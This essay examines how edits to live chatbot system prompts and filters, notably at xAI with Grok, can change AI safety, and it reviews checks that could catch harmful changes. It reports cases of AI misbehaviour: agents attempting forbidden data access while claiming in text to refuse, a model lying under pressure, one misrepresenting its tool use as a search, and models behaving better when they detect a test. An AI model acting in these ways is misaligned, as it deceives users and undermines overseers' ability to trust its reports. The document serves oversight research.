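How much harm a bad edit could do depends on the other safeguards. In its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute described Grok 4 as having narrow filters against biological and chemical weapons but relying on "existing system prompts" against radiological and nuclear ones. A careless edit could therefore have removed the only dedicated nuclear safeguard that the institute listed. The model's trained refusals would have remained, and xAI had concluded that its models did not substantially increase nuclear risk, partly because nuclear material is strictly controlled. By June 2026, xAI listed filters for all four types of weapon. Having several safeguards helps when one fails by accident, but it helps less when one employee or one code update can change more than one of them.

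In its 2025 framework, xAI wrote that it used the system prompt to tell its models not to deceive or deliberately mislead users, as a protection against loss of control. The June 2026 version does not mention this instruction. xAI may have deleted it from Grok's prompt, or may only have stopped listing it in the framework.

xAI may well have the missing rules somewhere else. In May 2025 it promised to stop employees from changing prompts without review, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reported, and security standards of the kind it follows normally deal with the approval of changes. But xAI wrote all three frameworks after making that promise and put it in none of them.

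### Filters at other developers

Other developers also rely on safeguards that they can change without retraining the main model. The Future of Life Institute's index and a review by the non-profit SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe what the 2025 versions of their frameworks required:

- **OpenAI** gave examples of safeguards without committing itself to particular ones. GPT-5 relied partly on classifiers that monitored conversations as they happened.
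- **Anthropic** promised to revisit and reapprove its safeguards at least once a year. For its higher-risk models, it also had to decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk was still acceptable, and to review the system's performance at a "reasonable cadence".
- **Google DeepMind** said that it might update its safeguards if monitoring after release showed a need.
- **Meta** named misuse filters as one option among several and left the choice to each risk assessment.
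- **Microsoft** promised to evaluate its models again at least every six months, to see whether fine-tuning and new tools had made them more capable.

Going by these descriptions, most of the reviews happen on a schedule or in response to evidence of a problem. If a developer loosened a filter the day after an annual review, the next scheduled one might be almost a year away. The exception is OpenAI's change-management rule for High-capability models. Under that rule, editing a filter would itself trigger testing and approval, though the rule's purpose is security.

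Developers can be more careful than their frameworks require, as Anthropic was with its new biology filter in 2026. Critics worry about the next change, when the company may be in more of a hurry and no published rule sets a minimum level of care.

### The insider argument

Capability tests cannot measure how many employees can change what a model tells everyone else. If one person can do this alone, the danger comes from access rights and exists even if the model passes every test.

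Suppose $n$ employees can each edit a live prompt without approval, and each has an independent chance $p$ of making a seriously harmful edit in a given year. The chance of at least one such edit is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.5\%$, the chance is about 22% a year if fifty people have access and about 2.5% if five do. These numbers are invented. The formula doesn't include the model's capabilities, which affect how bad the edit could be but not how likely it is.

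*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that companies use internally. It discusses employees and contractors who might misuse a model catastrophically, steal it or maliciously modify it. Their motives could range from a personal grievance to spying for a foreign government. Leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders. The paper proposes that developers report on their defences anyway, but mostly in confidence to regulators, since a detailed public account could help a malicious employee.

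*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) comes closer to addressing system-prompt changes. It points out that access to an internal system may include access to its system prompt, and that in some cases a whole company may have access to the system. It also quotes the companies' promise at the Seoul summit to invest in insider-threat safeguards "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". A company could keep that promise and still let any engineer change its chatbot's system prompt.

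Neither paper is mainly about live chatbots, but the argument plausibly extends to them, because an edit to a public chatbot reaches far more people than a change to an internal model. The papers also concentrate on deliberate wrongdoing, whereas the xAI employee who edited Grok's prompt in February 2025 reportedly thought the change would help. A rule requiring a second person's approval could stop both malicious and well-meant edits.

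The Grok incident in May 2025 led others to make a broader version of the argument. Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025), in *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, warned that tools meant to make AI safer could make it much more dangerous. The system prompt is one such tool, since a developer can use it to make a model refuse a dangerous request, and someone with the same access can use it to make the model repeat a political claim to millions of people.

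Neither of the unauthorised edits to Grok led to harm near the level of a severe risk, as a defender of the frameworks would point out. But xAI's 2026 framework also covers harmful manipulation, which could include an employee secretly steering a chatbot's political answers. The framework requires xAI to name the threats its security should withstand, including insiders, but the protections it describes mainly concern theft and do not mention changes an insider might make.

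Limits on employees' access do not help if a company's leader wants the harmful edit. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* notes that people doubted xAI's claim that a rogue employee was responsible, given the number of such incidents at the company and its owner's politics. It argues for a public right to know what a chatbot's prompt says. Publishing the prompt would let outsiders see a harmful edit no matter who made it.

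However, this works only if the published text is complete. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, available on a $300-a-month plan, refused to show its system prompt, although the regular Grok 4 did so (Willison, 2025, *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). The report was second-hand, and its source wished to remain anonymous. xAI's faulty code update that same month is stronger evidence of the problem because it added instructions that did not appear in the public prompt files.

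### What members of Congress asked

Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 led to several letters from Congress. On 11 July, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, Tom Suozzi and Don Bacon led a letter to Elon Musk that sixteen other members signed. They expressed "grave concern about the internal actions that led to this dark turn", according to *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm Over Grok AI* (2025), from Gottheimer's office. Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025) reported that they also asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts came from biases in the training data and weights.

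A second bipartisan letter, dated 21 July, described as reckless xAI's failure to take "reasonable measures" against hate speech. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025) states that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. *Scoop* (Axios, 2025) described the letter as part of growing congressional scrutiny of how xAI developed Grok and tested it before deployment.

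Jewish Democrats in the House wrote to the defence secretary because the Pentagon had just announced a $200 million contract with xAI. In the letter, which Jewish Insider (2025) published, they noted that Grok's antisemitic posts appeared soon after Musk announced on 4 July that Grok was much improved, and said this timing raised questions about his "potential direct influence over the output of Grok for Government". They also warned against relying on a product "subject to the whims of an unaccountable CEO", according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025). The timing does not prove that Musk ordered anything, but a rule for ordinary employees would not settle their worry about a chief executive.

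xAI's head of legal, Lily Lim, replied to the first letter that the posts were the result of an "unintended update" to Grok's code, Jewish Insider reported. If she was right, the main fault lay in how xAI changed a live system, and not in the weights, as the House members had suspected. Musk's own account was less tidy. He posted that xAI staff had worked for hours on a fix through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model, according to News From The States. His remark gives some support to the House members' suspicion. It also suggests that xAI was trying out new instructions over a few hours, which is the kind of change that the critics want a rule for.

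### How outside reviewers score the frameworks

SaferAI's review is the most detailed independent assessment of the frameworks' commitments. Lily Stelling and her colleagues based 65 weighted criteria on practices from high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored twelve companies on each criterion, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them for consistency.

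The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while Cohere came last with 8%. xAI scored 16% overall, but only 5% for "risk treatment", which covers safeguards and monitoring, the lowest of the twelve. These criteria bear most directly on changes after release:

| What the reviewers looked for | Highest score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that safeguards still work | 43% (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 6 |
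| A set frequency for testing capabilities again | 100% (Anthropic) | 7 |
| Allowance for fine-tuning and other later improvements | 50% (Anthropic and Microsoft) | 7 |
| A process for finding new kinds of risk after release | 50% (Meta and Cohere) | 9 |
| Internal audits of risk management | 50% (Microsoft) | At least 7 |

Companies were more precise about security, where the best score was 74%, than about safeguards against misuse, such as filters and refusal training, where it was 40%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams could borrow from established cybersecurity practice, while AI safeguards have no equivalent. This only partly justifies the lack of precision about live updates, because software companies have long had rules on who may change a running system, and a developer could apply those rules to a prompt or a filter without new science.

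The reviewers also saw monitoring commitments weaken. In its earlier framework, Google DeepMind said that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release, "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models. In the September 2025 version, it said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. It also dropped a list of what the monitoring should draw on, including misuse incidents and continued testing of safeguards.

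These scores have limits, most of which the reviewers acknowledge. They chose a demanding standard for a young industry, and they graded only documents, not how companies behave. A company can do more or less than its framework requires. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, despite having committed to share evaluation results. The scores are also out of date for some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, which have since revised their frameworks. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

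The Future of Life Institute's index is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas, and draws on more than the frameworks. It compares eight companies' safeguards with the measures in the EU's Code of Practice. It found no published framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and found that xAI's safeguards, including system prompts, did not correspond to xAI's own risk thresholds. The xAI finding strengthens the complaint about prompts, because a reader cannot tell from the framework how much the prompt is supposed to contribute to xAI's result on a threshold.

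Neither assessment reports how many people at a company can edit a live prompt, how often they do so or what they test first. If a developer had strict approval rules but left them out of its framework, SaferAI would have given it no credit for them. Low scores therefore support the claim that the frameworks include too little about changes after release, but they don't show that developers make those changes carelessly.

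### Changes to the frameworks themselves

Another reason for the critics' distrust is that companies often change the rules without clearly saying what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions of the frameworks. For each material change, such as a weaker verb or a removed threshold, it examined whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

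An account can mention a group of changes without identifying the particular one. Zhu therefore calculated two rates. If $M$ is the number of material changes, $S$ the number that the account leaves out entirely and $P$ the number that it identifies only in part, then

$$\text{strict rate}=\frac{S+P}{M}=\frac{118+134}{392}\approx 64\%, \qquad \text{lenient rate}=\frac{S}{M}=\frac{118}{392}\approx 30\%.$$

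Companies did not mention about a third of their changes, and readers could clearly identify only about another third. Excluding new commitments, 75% of the changes weakened, removed or relocated an existing commitment. On the strict measure, 70% of these were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu does not claim that companies hid the weaker promises on purpose. The people who write announcements may be more eager to describe what they have added.

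The rates leave out xAI because it published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu counted 44 material changes between xAI's frameworks of December 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 10 strengthened one and 10 were new. A reader could find a difference like the missing instruction against deception only by comparing the two versions.

Some revisions don't fit the pattern. Google DeepMind's change from version 3.0 to 3.1 strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. It explained that one publicly at length, but Zhu found that 58 of the 86 material changes still counted as silent under the strict measure.

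The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Other models often disagreed with him about whether an announcement was full or partial, which affects the strict rate more than the lenient one. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49%. Without a comparison to other industries, it is also hard to say whether these figures are unusually high.

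Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. A marked-up copy would be enough. The same idea would work for system prompts, and Willison's archive of Claude's published prompts already comes close. But Zhu measured changes to companies' promises, and nobody seems to have counted changes to live chatbots in a similar way. Outsiders couldn't do this for ChatGPT because OpenAI keeps its prompts private.

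## How far a change of instructions can alter behaviour and severe risk

Product review may not be enough for prompt edits if an edit can change more than a chatbot's tone. Researchers have studied this by varying a model's system prompt while keeping its weights fixed, but mostly for behaviour much less serious than severe harm.

A change in what surrounds the model can raise risk in three ways:

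1. It can unlock something the model could already do but usually doesn't. A better description of a task, for example, may get better work out of the same weights.
2. It can remove an instruction that served as a safeguard. The model knows no more than before, but more of what it knows reaches users.
3. It can add a tool or a permission, so that the model can read a company's files or send an email, which no wording could have achieved without the tool.

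Of these changes, only a new tool or permission can raise the maximum help a model can give, which worst-case testing is meant to measure. Engineers often combine the changes, because a new tool usually comes with new prompt lines describing it.

### Refusal of harmful requests

A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured these two effects separately. They wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of detail, with three wordings per level. Under every prompt, ten models with downloadable weights responded to 850 requests, some harmful and others that only sounded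 dangerous.

Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses, and $z$ the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A high $d'$ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones well. A low $c$ means that it refuses readily.

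The prompts mostly changed $c$, which averaged 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing and 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering. It was higher under the prompts that favoured answering for all thirteen models. Average $d'$ changed much less, from 2.46 under the prompts that favoured answering to 2.25 under prompts that asked the model to rely on evidence. More detailed instructions also made models refuse more without reliably improving their judgement.

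Going by these numbers, the effect is modest. With $d'$ at 2.4, switching from the refusing prompts to the answering ones lowers the share of unsafe requests refused from about 82% to 74%, and the share of safe requests refused from about 7% to 4%. The choice of model affected readiness to refuse far more than the family of prompt did. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.94 for the model and 0.29 for the family of prompt.

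The study provides little evidence about the strongest models, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each given only 28 to 30 requests. A small model sorted the answers into types, and a human who checked 105 of them agreed with the final label 69% of the time.

The effect can be much larger when the danger is harder to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on harmful requests whose purpose becomes clear only when a model combines information from a long text. Adding an instruction to consider the potential harm of the combined information made all three models tested safer. For GPT-oss-20b, the share of safe responses rose from 68% to 97% overall, and from 40% to 95% in the worst case reported. Deleting such an instruction from a product that already had it could presumably reduce safety by a similar amount. The researchers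 also tried 100 harmless but sensitive queries at three text lengths, and the instruction's effect on needless refusals varied by model.

*OffTopicEval* (2025) tested a milder behaviour, whether a chatbot built for one purpose refuses questions about another. The researchers divided a system prompt into eight paragraphs and added them one at a time. Llama 3.3 refused 18% of plainly off-topic questions with one paragraph, 75% with six and 71% with all eight. A Mistral model refused 89% with only the first paragraph, and adding the rest increased this little. Accuracy on the questions the chatbots were supposed to answer hardly changed, so a developer who tested only accuracy would have missed the effect on refusals.

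### Sycophancy and honesty

Current models respond strongly to instructions about flattery. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6. In each of 390 scenarios, another AI model played a user who sent five messages and kept pushing for a preferred answer. Every scenario was run with a baseline system prompt and again with one that told the tested model to put accuracy first. A separate model judged the conversations.

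With the accuracy prompt, the share of conversations containing a sycophantic failure fell for all eight models. The smallest drop was GPT-6 Astra's, from 27.4% to 3.1%, and the largest was Gemini 3.8 Flash's, from 64.4% to 7.4%. The average rate of the most common failure, giving up a sound position under pressure without new evidence, fell from 33% to 5%. Repeat runs differed by only 3 to 5 points, so chance does not explain the change.

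In 110 other scenarios, however, the accuracy prompt led to more replies that ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared about their feelings or situation. The rate rose for all eight models, though the increase was statistically significant for only five. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it went from 5.5% to 41.8%. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more for the four models they tested, with no more cold replies than at baseline. They had tuned it to the same rules they used for scoring, so it may do less well elsewhere.

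None of these prompts told a model to be more agreeable. The two invented lines about the restaurant would push the other way, and the study didn't measure how much they would change a model's behaviour. But it shows that a few lines can change how a model handles a user who wants approval, which helps explain why OpenAI tried a prompt edit first when ChatGPT became too flattering.

There is less evidence on honesty. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a test of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to contradict its own beliefs. Grok 4 still lied in 43% of cases when its system prompt included an instruction to be honest. xAI says the prompt "sharply reduces" deception, but it did not publish the rate without the prompt, so outsiders cannot tell how large the reduction is.

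### Political slant

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, found that telling a model in the system prompt to answer from the left or from the right usually had little effect. They tested five wordings of this instruction on 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. GPT-4.1 and most of the small open models changed few answers, and not always in a consistent direction. Spelling out a position on nine topics, such as gun control and immigration, made little difference. Only GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the very small Gemma 2 2B changed their answers markedly. For the models in general, politically slanted example questions in the user's message had more effect than the system prompt.

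Most of these models were small or old, and a one-word answer cannot show slant in emphasis or tone. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the questions, most models shifted in the opposite direction from the one expected, which suggests that the test partly measured a response to the format.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites contrary work by Bućan and colleagues, in which the political answer depended on a persona written into the system prompt rather than on the choice of model. The two findings may differ because of the models or the questions, so neither can be safely applied to a particular chatbot. Experimenters also try only a few fixed wordings, whereas a developer who wants a certain slant can keep rewriting the prompt until it works. Successive changes to Grok's instructions in July 2025 did move many of its answers to the right.

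### Agents

The consequences are more serious when a model can act. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including drug trials, finance and law, and then asked them for data they should not access. The system prompts differed only in their endings. One version added nothing, one told the model to check that each action was authorised and to decline requests that seemed to violate privacy rules, and one encouraged it to use its tools freely.

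The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs, including some control runs with legitimate requests. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a model attempted no forbidden action. Each figure is based on about 750 runs.

| Model | No special ending | Told to check authorisation | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
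| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

A few sentences at the end of a prompt changed GPT-5.2's score by 57 points and Claude's by 21. Claude scored high mainly because it used tools less often. Without a special ending, it used no tools in 74% of runs. In runs where a model used at least one tool, all six models avoided forbidden actions only 11% to 24% of the time.

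A model's written refusal was also a poor guide to what it did. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused 266 requests in its final text but had attempted the forbidden action in 211 of those cases. A developer that checked an edited prompt only by reading the chatbot's replies would have counted those 211 attempts as successful refusals.

The harm in this experiment was exposure of private data, which is far below a severe risk, and developers have since released stronger models. But how readily agents take forbidden actions also matters for cyberattacks and loss of control, and the experiment shows that ordinary product wording can change this. An engineer might add a line like "Use the tools proactively" to make an assistant more helpful.

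### Why a test under one prompt may not hold under another

If a company required an agent to avoid forbidden actions in at least 70% of runs like those in the table, GPT-5.2 would pass with the cautious ending (73%) and fail without it (31%). If the company tested the cautious version and someone later cut the ending to save space, the test result would no longer apply to the system in use.

Developers cannot always predict an edit's effect by reading it carefully. DeepSeek V3.2 used its tools less when the prompt encouraged it to use them more, and Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why. Where a sentence appears can also change the response. In an example from *Position is Power* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku described heterosexual people in religious terms when the system prompt said that the user was a Christian, but in secular terms when the user said so. Users' wording can affect responses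 too. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues replaced politically contested terms with others without changing the substance of the question. Models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones.

Developers differ in whether they test models with the instructions used in public. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports that xAI put the same safety text before every conversation with this coding model, both in tests and in public use. The test results therefore apply to the public version as long as that text stays the same. Anthropic evaluates Claude on conversations about suicide and self-harm without its system prompt, to get a clearer view of the model itself. Prompt edits cannot make these results out of date, but the results do not show exactly what users of the app will get.

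In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. It said that updates to the system prompt on Claude's website had "largely dealt with" these and some child-safety problems, and that it was working on them in training for future models. Until then, part of the protection depended on text that Anthropic revises periodically. Anthropic's prompt does not apply to the API, so a business building on Fable 5 would have had to write its own.

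### What trained refusals and filters limit

A prompt edit has less effect if the model has learned to refuse regardless of the prompt. xAI trains its models to rank the company's safety policy above other instructions, and tests this by adding a hostile system message to harmful requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 both with and without the message. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the message lowered the share of harmful requests that the model answered, from 7% to 2% for one version and from 5% to 0% for the other. An obvious attack may have made the bad intent easier to recognise. For Grok 4, the message raised the rate only from 0% to 1%.

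These are good results, but they mainly show what an outside customer could achieve. On Grok Code Fast 1, xAI's own safety text stays in place before a customer's system message. An xAI employee could delete that text, and the card gives no results for the model without it. xAI also found that the safety text "reduces the amount of training required". If xAI trained the model less because it could rely on this text, the model's refusals without it might be weaker than these results suggest.

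A separate filter is a firmer limit, because an edit to the main model's prompt leaves the filter unchanged. Let $r(s)$ be the share of dangerous requests that the model would answer under prompt $s$, and $f$ the share that a filter on incoming requests fails to stop. The share $g(s)$ that gets a dangerous answer satisfies

$$g(s) \le \min\{r(s),\, f\}.$$

Suppose the filter misses 2% of dangerous requests, and a careless edit raises $r$ from 1% to 30%. At most 2% of dangerous requests can get through, however bad the edit. But if the filter's mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the share getting through would still rise thirtyfold, from 0.02% to 0.6%. In practice the mistakes are probably related, because a disguised request may get past both.

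An input filter limits the effect of a prompt change only on the subjects the filter covers. According to xAI, Grok 4.20's input filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. The response to indirect requests and other subjects still depends on the model's training and its prompt. When xAI released Grok 4, it judged its basic refusal policy sufficient against cyberattacks because the model was much weaker at hacking than human professionals. That reasoning would not apply to a model with strong cyber capabilities.

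Software outside the model can limit what an agent's tools return, and a bad prompt edit does less damage if the agent's permissions are narrow. In some runs, Cartagena and Teixeira had a program block forbidden actions and remove personal data from results. The models attempted forbidden actions about as often as before, although the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points. But when the prompt had no special ending, the share of runs in which private data appeared in the reply after a forbidden attempt fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

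According to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has extra safety measures for knowledge that people could use for good or harm. Mythos 5.1 lacks those measures, and only approved organisations can use it. Anthropic evidently thinks that removing safeguards can change the risk a great deal even when the weights stay the same. However, this example involves removing whole layers of protection, not deleting a line from a prompt.

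### Whether a prompt edit can cross a capability threshold

None of these experiments tested a prompt edit against a capability threshold, so they don't show whether an edit alone can move a current model across one.

Testers remove safeguards before running a well-designed capability test, so removing one later should not change the result. xAI removed the safeguards from Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 before measuring what the models knew about biology, chemistry and hacking. Deleting a refusal instruction later would give the public more access to that knowledge but would not change the models' scores. An edit that brought out an ability the testers had missed could raise the scores.

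New tools are more likely than new instructions to make a difference. xAI tested Grok Code Fast 1 inside a program that gave it tools, because the company expected tools, "particularly search", to make the model more capable. For Grok 4, xAI published separate scores for the API and web versions. The web version scored higher on a test of practical virology (71% against 60%) but slightly lower on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols (44% against 47%). xAI didn't explain the differences, so we can't tell whether they came from tools, prompts or chance. Both versions scored far above the human experts' 22% on the virology test, so the 11-point gap probably didn't affect xAI's conclusion that Grok 4's biological abilities were its greatest concern.

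For a model already above a threshold, an instruction's effect on severe risk depends on how many dangerous requests get a useful answer with it and how many do without it. xAI wrote that including its refusal policy in Grok 4's system prompt "greatly reduces" the response rate on harmful queries, but it published only the rate with the policy in place.

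## Which checks could catch a harmful change, and how long they take

xAI could have found out how much its refusal policy contributes by running the same requests with and without it. Comparing an old version with a new one is one step in the kind of review that careful software companies give to changes in live systems. The two invented lines from the restaurant example, which tell a chatbot to be supportive about users' plans and to mention risks only if asked, will serve to show what each step does. Developers publish little about how long their reviews take, so the durations below are rough estimates except where a source gives them.

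Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that new programs and new configuration trigger most of the company's incidents. Configuration means the settings and text that a program reads as it runs, so a system prompt counts as configuration. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two large outages in late 2025 after it sent configuration changes to its whole network almost instantly. One disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and the other affected roughly 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. According to InfoQ (2026), Cloudflare already released new software in stages with automatic rollback, and after the outages it decided to release configuration in a similar way.

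### Reading the edit

The engineer first saves the edit in a version control system, which keeps every past version of a file and shows who changed it, when and why. Saving the edit takes minutes and doesn't detect harm by itself, but testers need the old text for comparison and engineers need it for a rollback. The record should also include the filters, tools, settings and model version in use, because a fault may come from the combination. Even a public record doesn't stop a bad edit. PolitiFact notes that xAI's July 2025 instruction to Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims was public.

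A second person then reads the edit and approves or rejects it. Reviewing two lines takes minutes, or a few hours if the reviewer is busy. A reviewer would probably have caught the line that told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk. But the software that deploys prompts has to block any unapproved edit, or people can bypass the review, as someone did at xAI in May 2025.

Reviewers are less reliable when the wording looks harmless. Some would accept both invented lines, perhaps because users had complained about too many warnings. If the edit affects a safeguard against severe risk, the reviewer should pass it to the people responsible for that safeguard.

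The next check compares the complete instructions before and after the change. A program can generate the full text that the model receives under each combination of settings and show the reviewer every difference. Ten on/off settings give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, too many to read one by one, but most of the differences will be the same two lines, and the program can group them. Building the program might take an engineer several days, after which each check takes minutes.

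This check has to run after code changes as well as prompt edits. If xAI had run it on the code update of 7 July 2025, the deprecated instructions would probably have appeared as new lines in Grok's input. The check would miss a fault that appears only later in a conversation, like Claude Code's lost reasoning, unless the program also simulates later messages. It would also miss server faults in which the software mishandles correct text.

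### Comparing answers under the old and new prompts

In a regression test, the model answers a fixed set of questions under both prompts. Automated tests of this kind take minutes to hours. Their first weakness is that small effects get lost in chance variation. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and the model solves about half of them. If the two runs are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

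$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 3.2\ \text{percentage points},$$

so a real drop of 3 points could easily pass for luck. With 5,000 tasks the standard error is 1 point. Using the same tasks for both prompts usually helps, because the tester can look only at the tasks where the results differ. The drop that Anthropic traced to Claude Code's length limit was also 3%, though the company hasn't said how many tasks its tests contained.

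A fixed set of questions also covers only the faults someone thought of. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI did not test its updates for sycophancy before release in April 2025, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. A test added after one incident may not catch the next fault.

OpenAI's researchers have since tried a method that depends less on foresight, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details. They then cut each conversation off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted the misbehaviour. The researchers built the method for new models, but a developer could also use it to test a new prompt on an existing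 model. Testing the two invented lines this way would show how the chatbot now answers real users' questions about their savings.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The paper compares these forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulating deployment predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7, about what chance would give.

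Some forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live systems, which is another reason to test the complete system rather than the prompt file. Over all 20 kinds, the method was also no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same, since many rates hardly changed.

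Models also seldom recognise replays of real conversations as tests, which is useful because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in public. When asked to distinguish evaluations from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with nearly all of the conventional tests.

Agents' conversations are harder to replay, because an untested version with real tools could do the damage that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers instead had another model simulate the tools' responses. Once that model could consult the original conversation, the relevant code and records of past tool use, an AI judge could no longer reliably tell the simulated runs from the real ones.

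Replaying ordinary conversations would still reveal little about severe risk, because very few people ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen. To assess that risk, a company needs adversarial testing, in which people or other models try to make the new version misbehave. Automated attacks take hours, and a careful attempt by experts takes days or longer. If someone deleted an instruction to decline detailed questions about pathogens, adversarial testing would be the check most likely to show how much protection was lost. It would probably miss the harm from the two lines about users' plans, because the people at risk aren't trying to attack anything.

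Finally, staff use the new version for a day or two, with a list of things to look for. For the two lines, they might say that they plan to leave a job, lend money to a relative or stop a treatment, and note whether the chatbot raises the obvious risk without being asked. They need the exact version that the public will get, a form for recording concerns, and someone with the authority to stop the release over them. The team that found HH too eager to validate users lacked that authority. People are good at noticing an odd manner but are unlikely to find rare faults. A tester who reads 200 replies has about a 2% chance of seeing a fault that affects one reply in 10,000.

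### Release in stages

The edit then goes to a small share of users as a canary release, for a day or more. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automates the comparison between the old version and the new, with a system that checks hundreds of thousands of changes a day, including configuration changes. Depending on the results, the release process can continue, roll back or alert a human. Frequent updates therefore don't justify skipping this step. But operators of services like Google's can monitor simple measures such as error rates, which don't show whether a chatbot has become too flattering. Chatbot developers have to build a grader for flattery, and it will make mistakes.

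Monitoring during and after the canary release needs stopping rules that the company sets in advance. For example, the system might automatically restore the old prompt if the share of replies that omit a serious risk doubles. Staff who choose the limit after seeing the numbers can usually find a reason to continue. OpenAI took two days to conclude that HH had gone wrong. Monitoring won't detect problems that nobody measures, and a rule triggered by small changes will also stop many harmless edits.

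Rollback is the last step. *Managing Deployments in the Age of the Microservice* (Schaevitz, 2017) gives rough recovery times for online services: minutes for configuration that a running program rereads, hours for a new server program, and days for an app on users' own devices. Engineers can restore a system prompt within minutes if they store it as the first kind of configuration, but a harmful change to it can also take effect everywhere within minutes. Returning to GPT-4o's earlier weights took about a day.

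Rolling back an update restores the earlier version but doesn't undo what users did in the meantime. The earlier version also has to be good, and in this case that version, GG, was also too flattering.

Cloudflare's experience suggests that these habits take time to build and can cause trouble of their own. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company needed more than two quarters to finish its programme. Partway through, on 20 February 2026, it had another outage, caused by a change that was part of the work to make changes safer. The change was meant to replace a risky manual process with an automatic one (Cloudflare, 2026).

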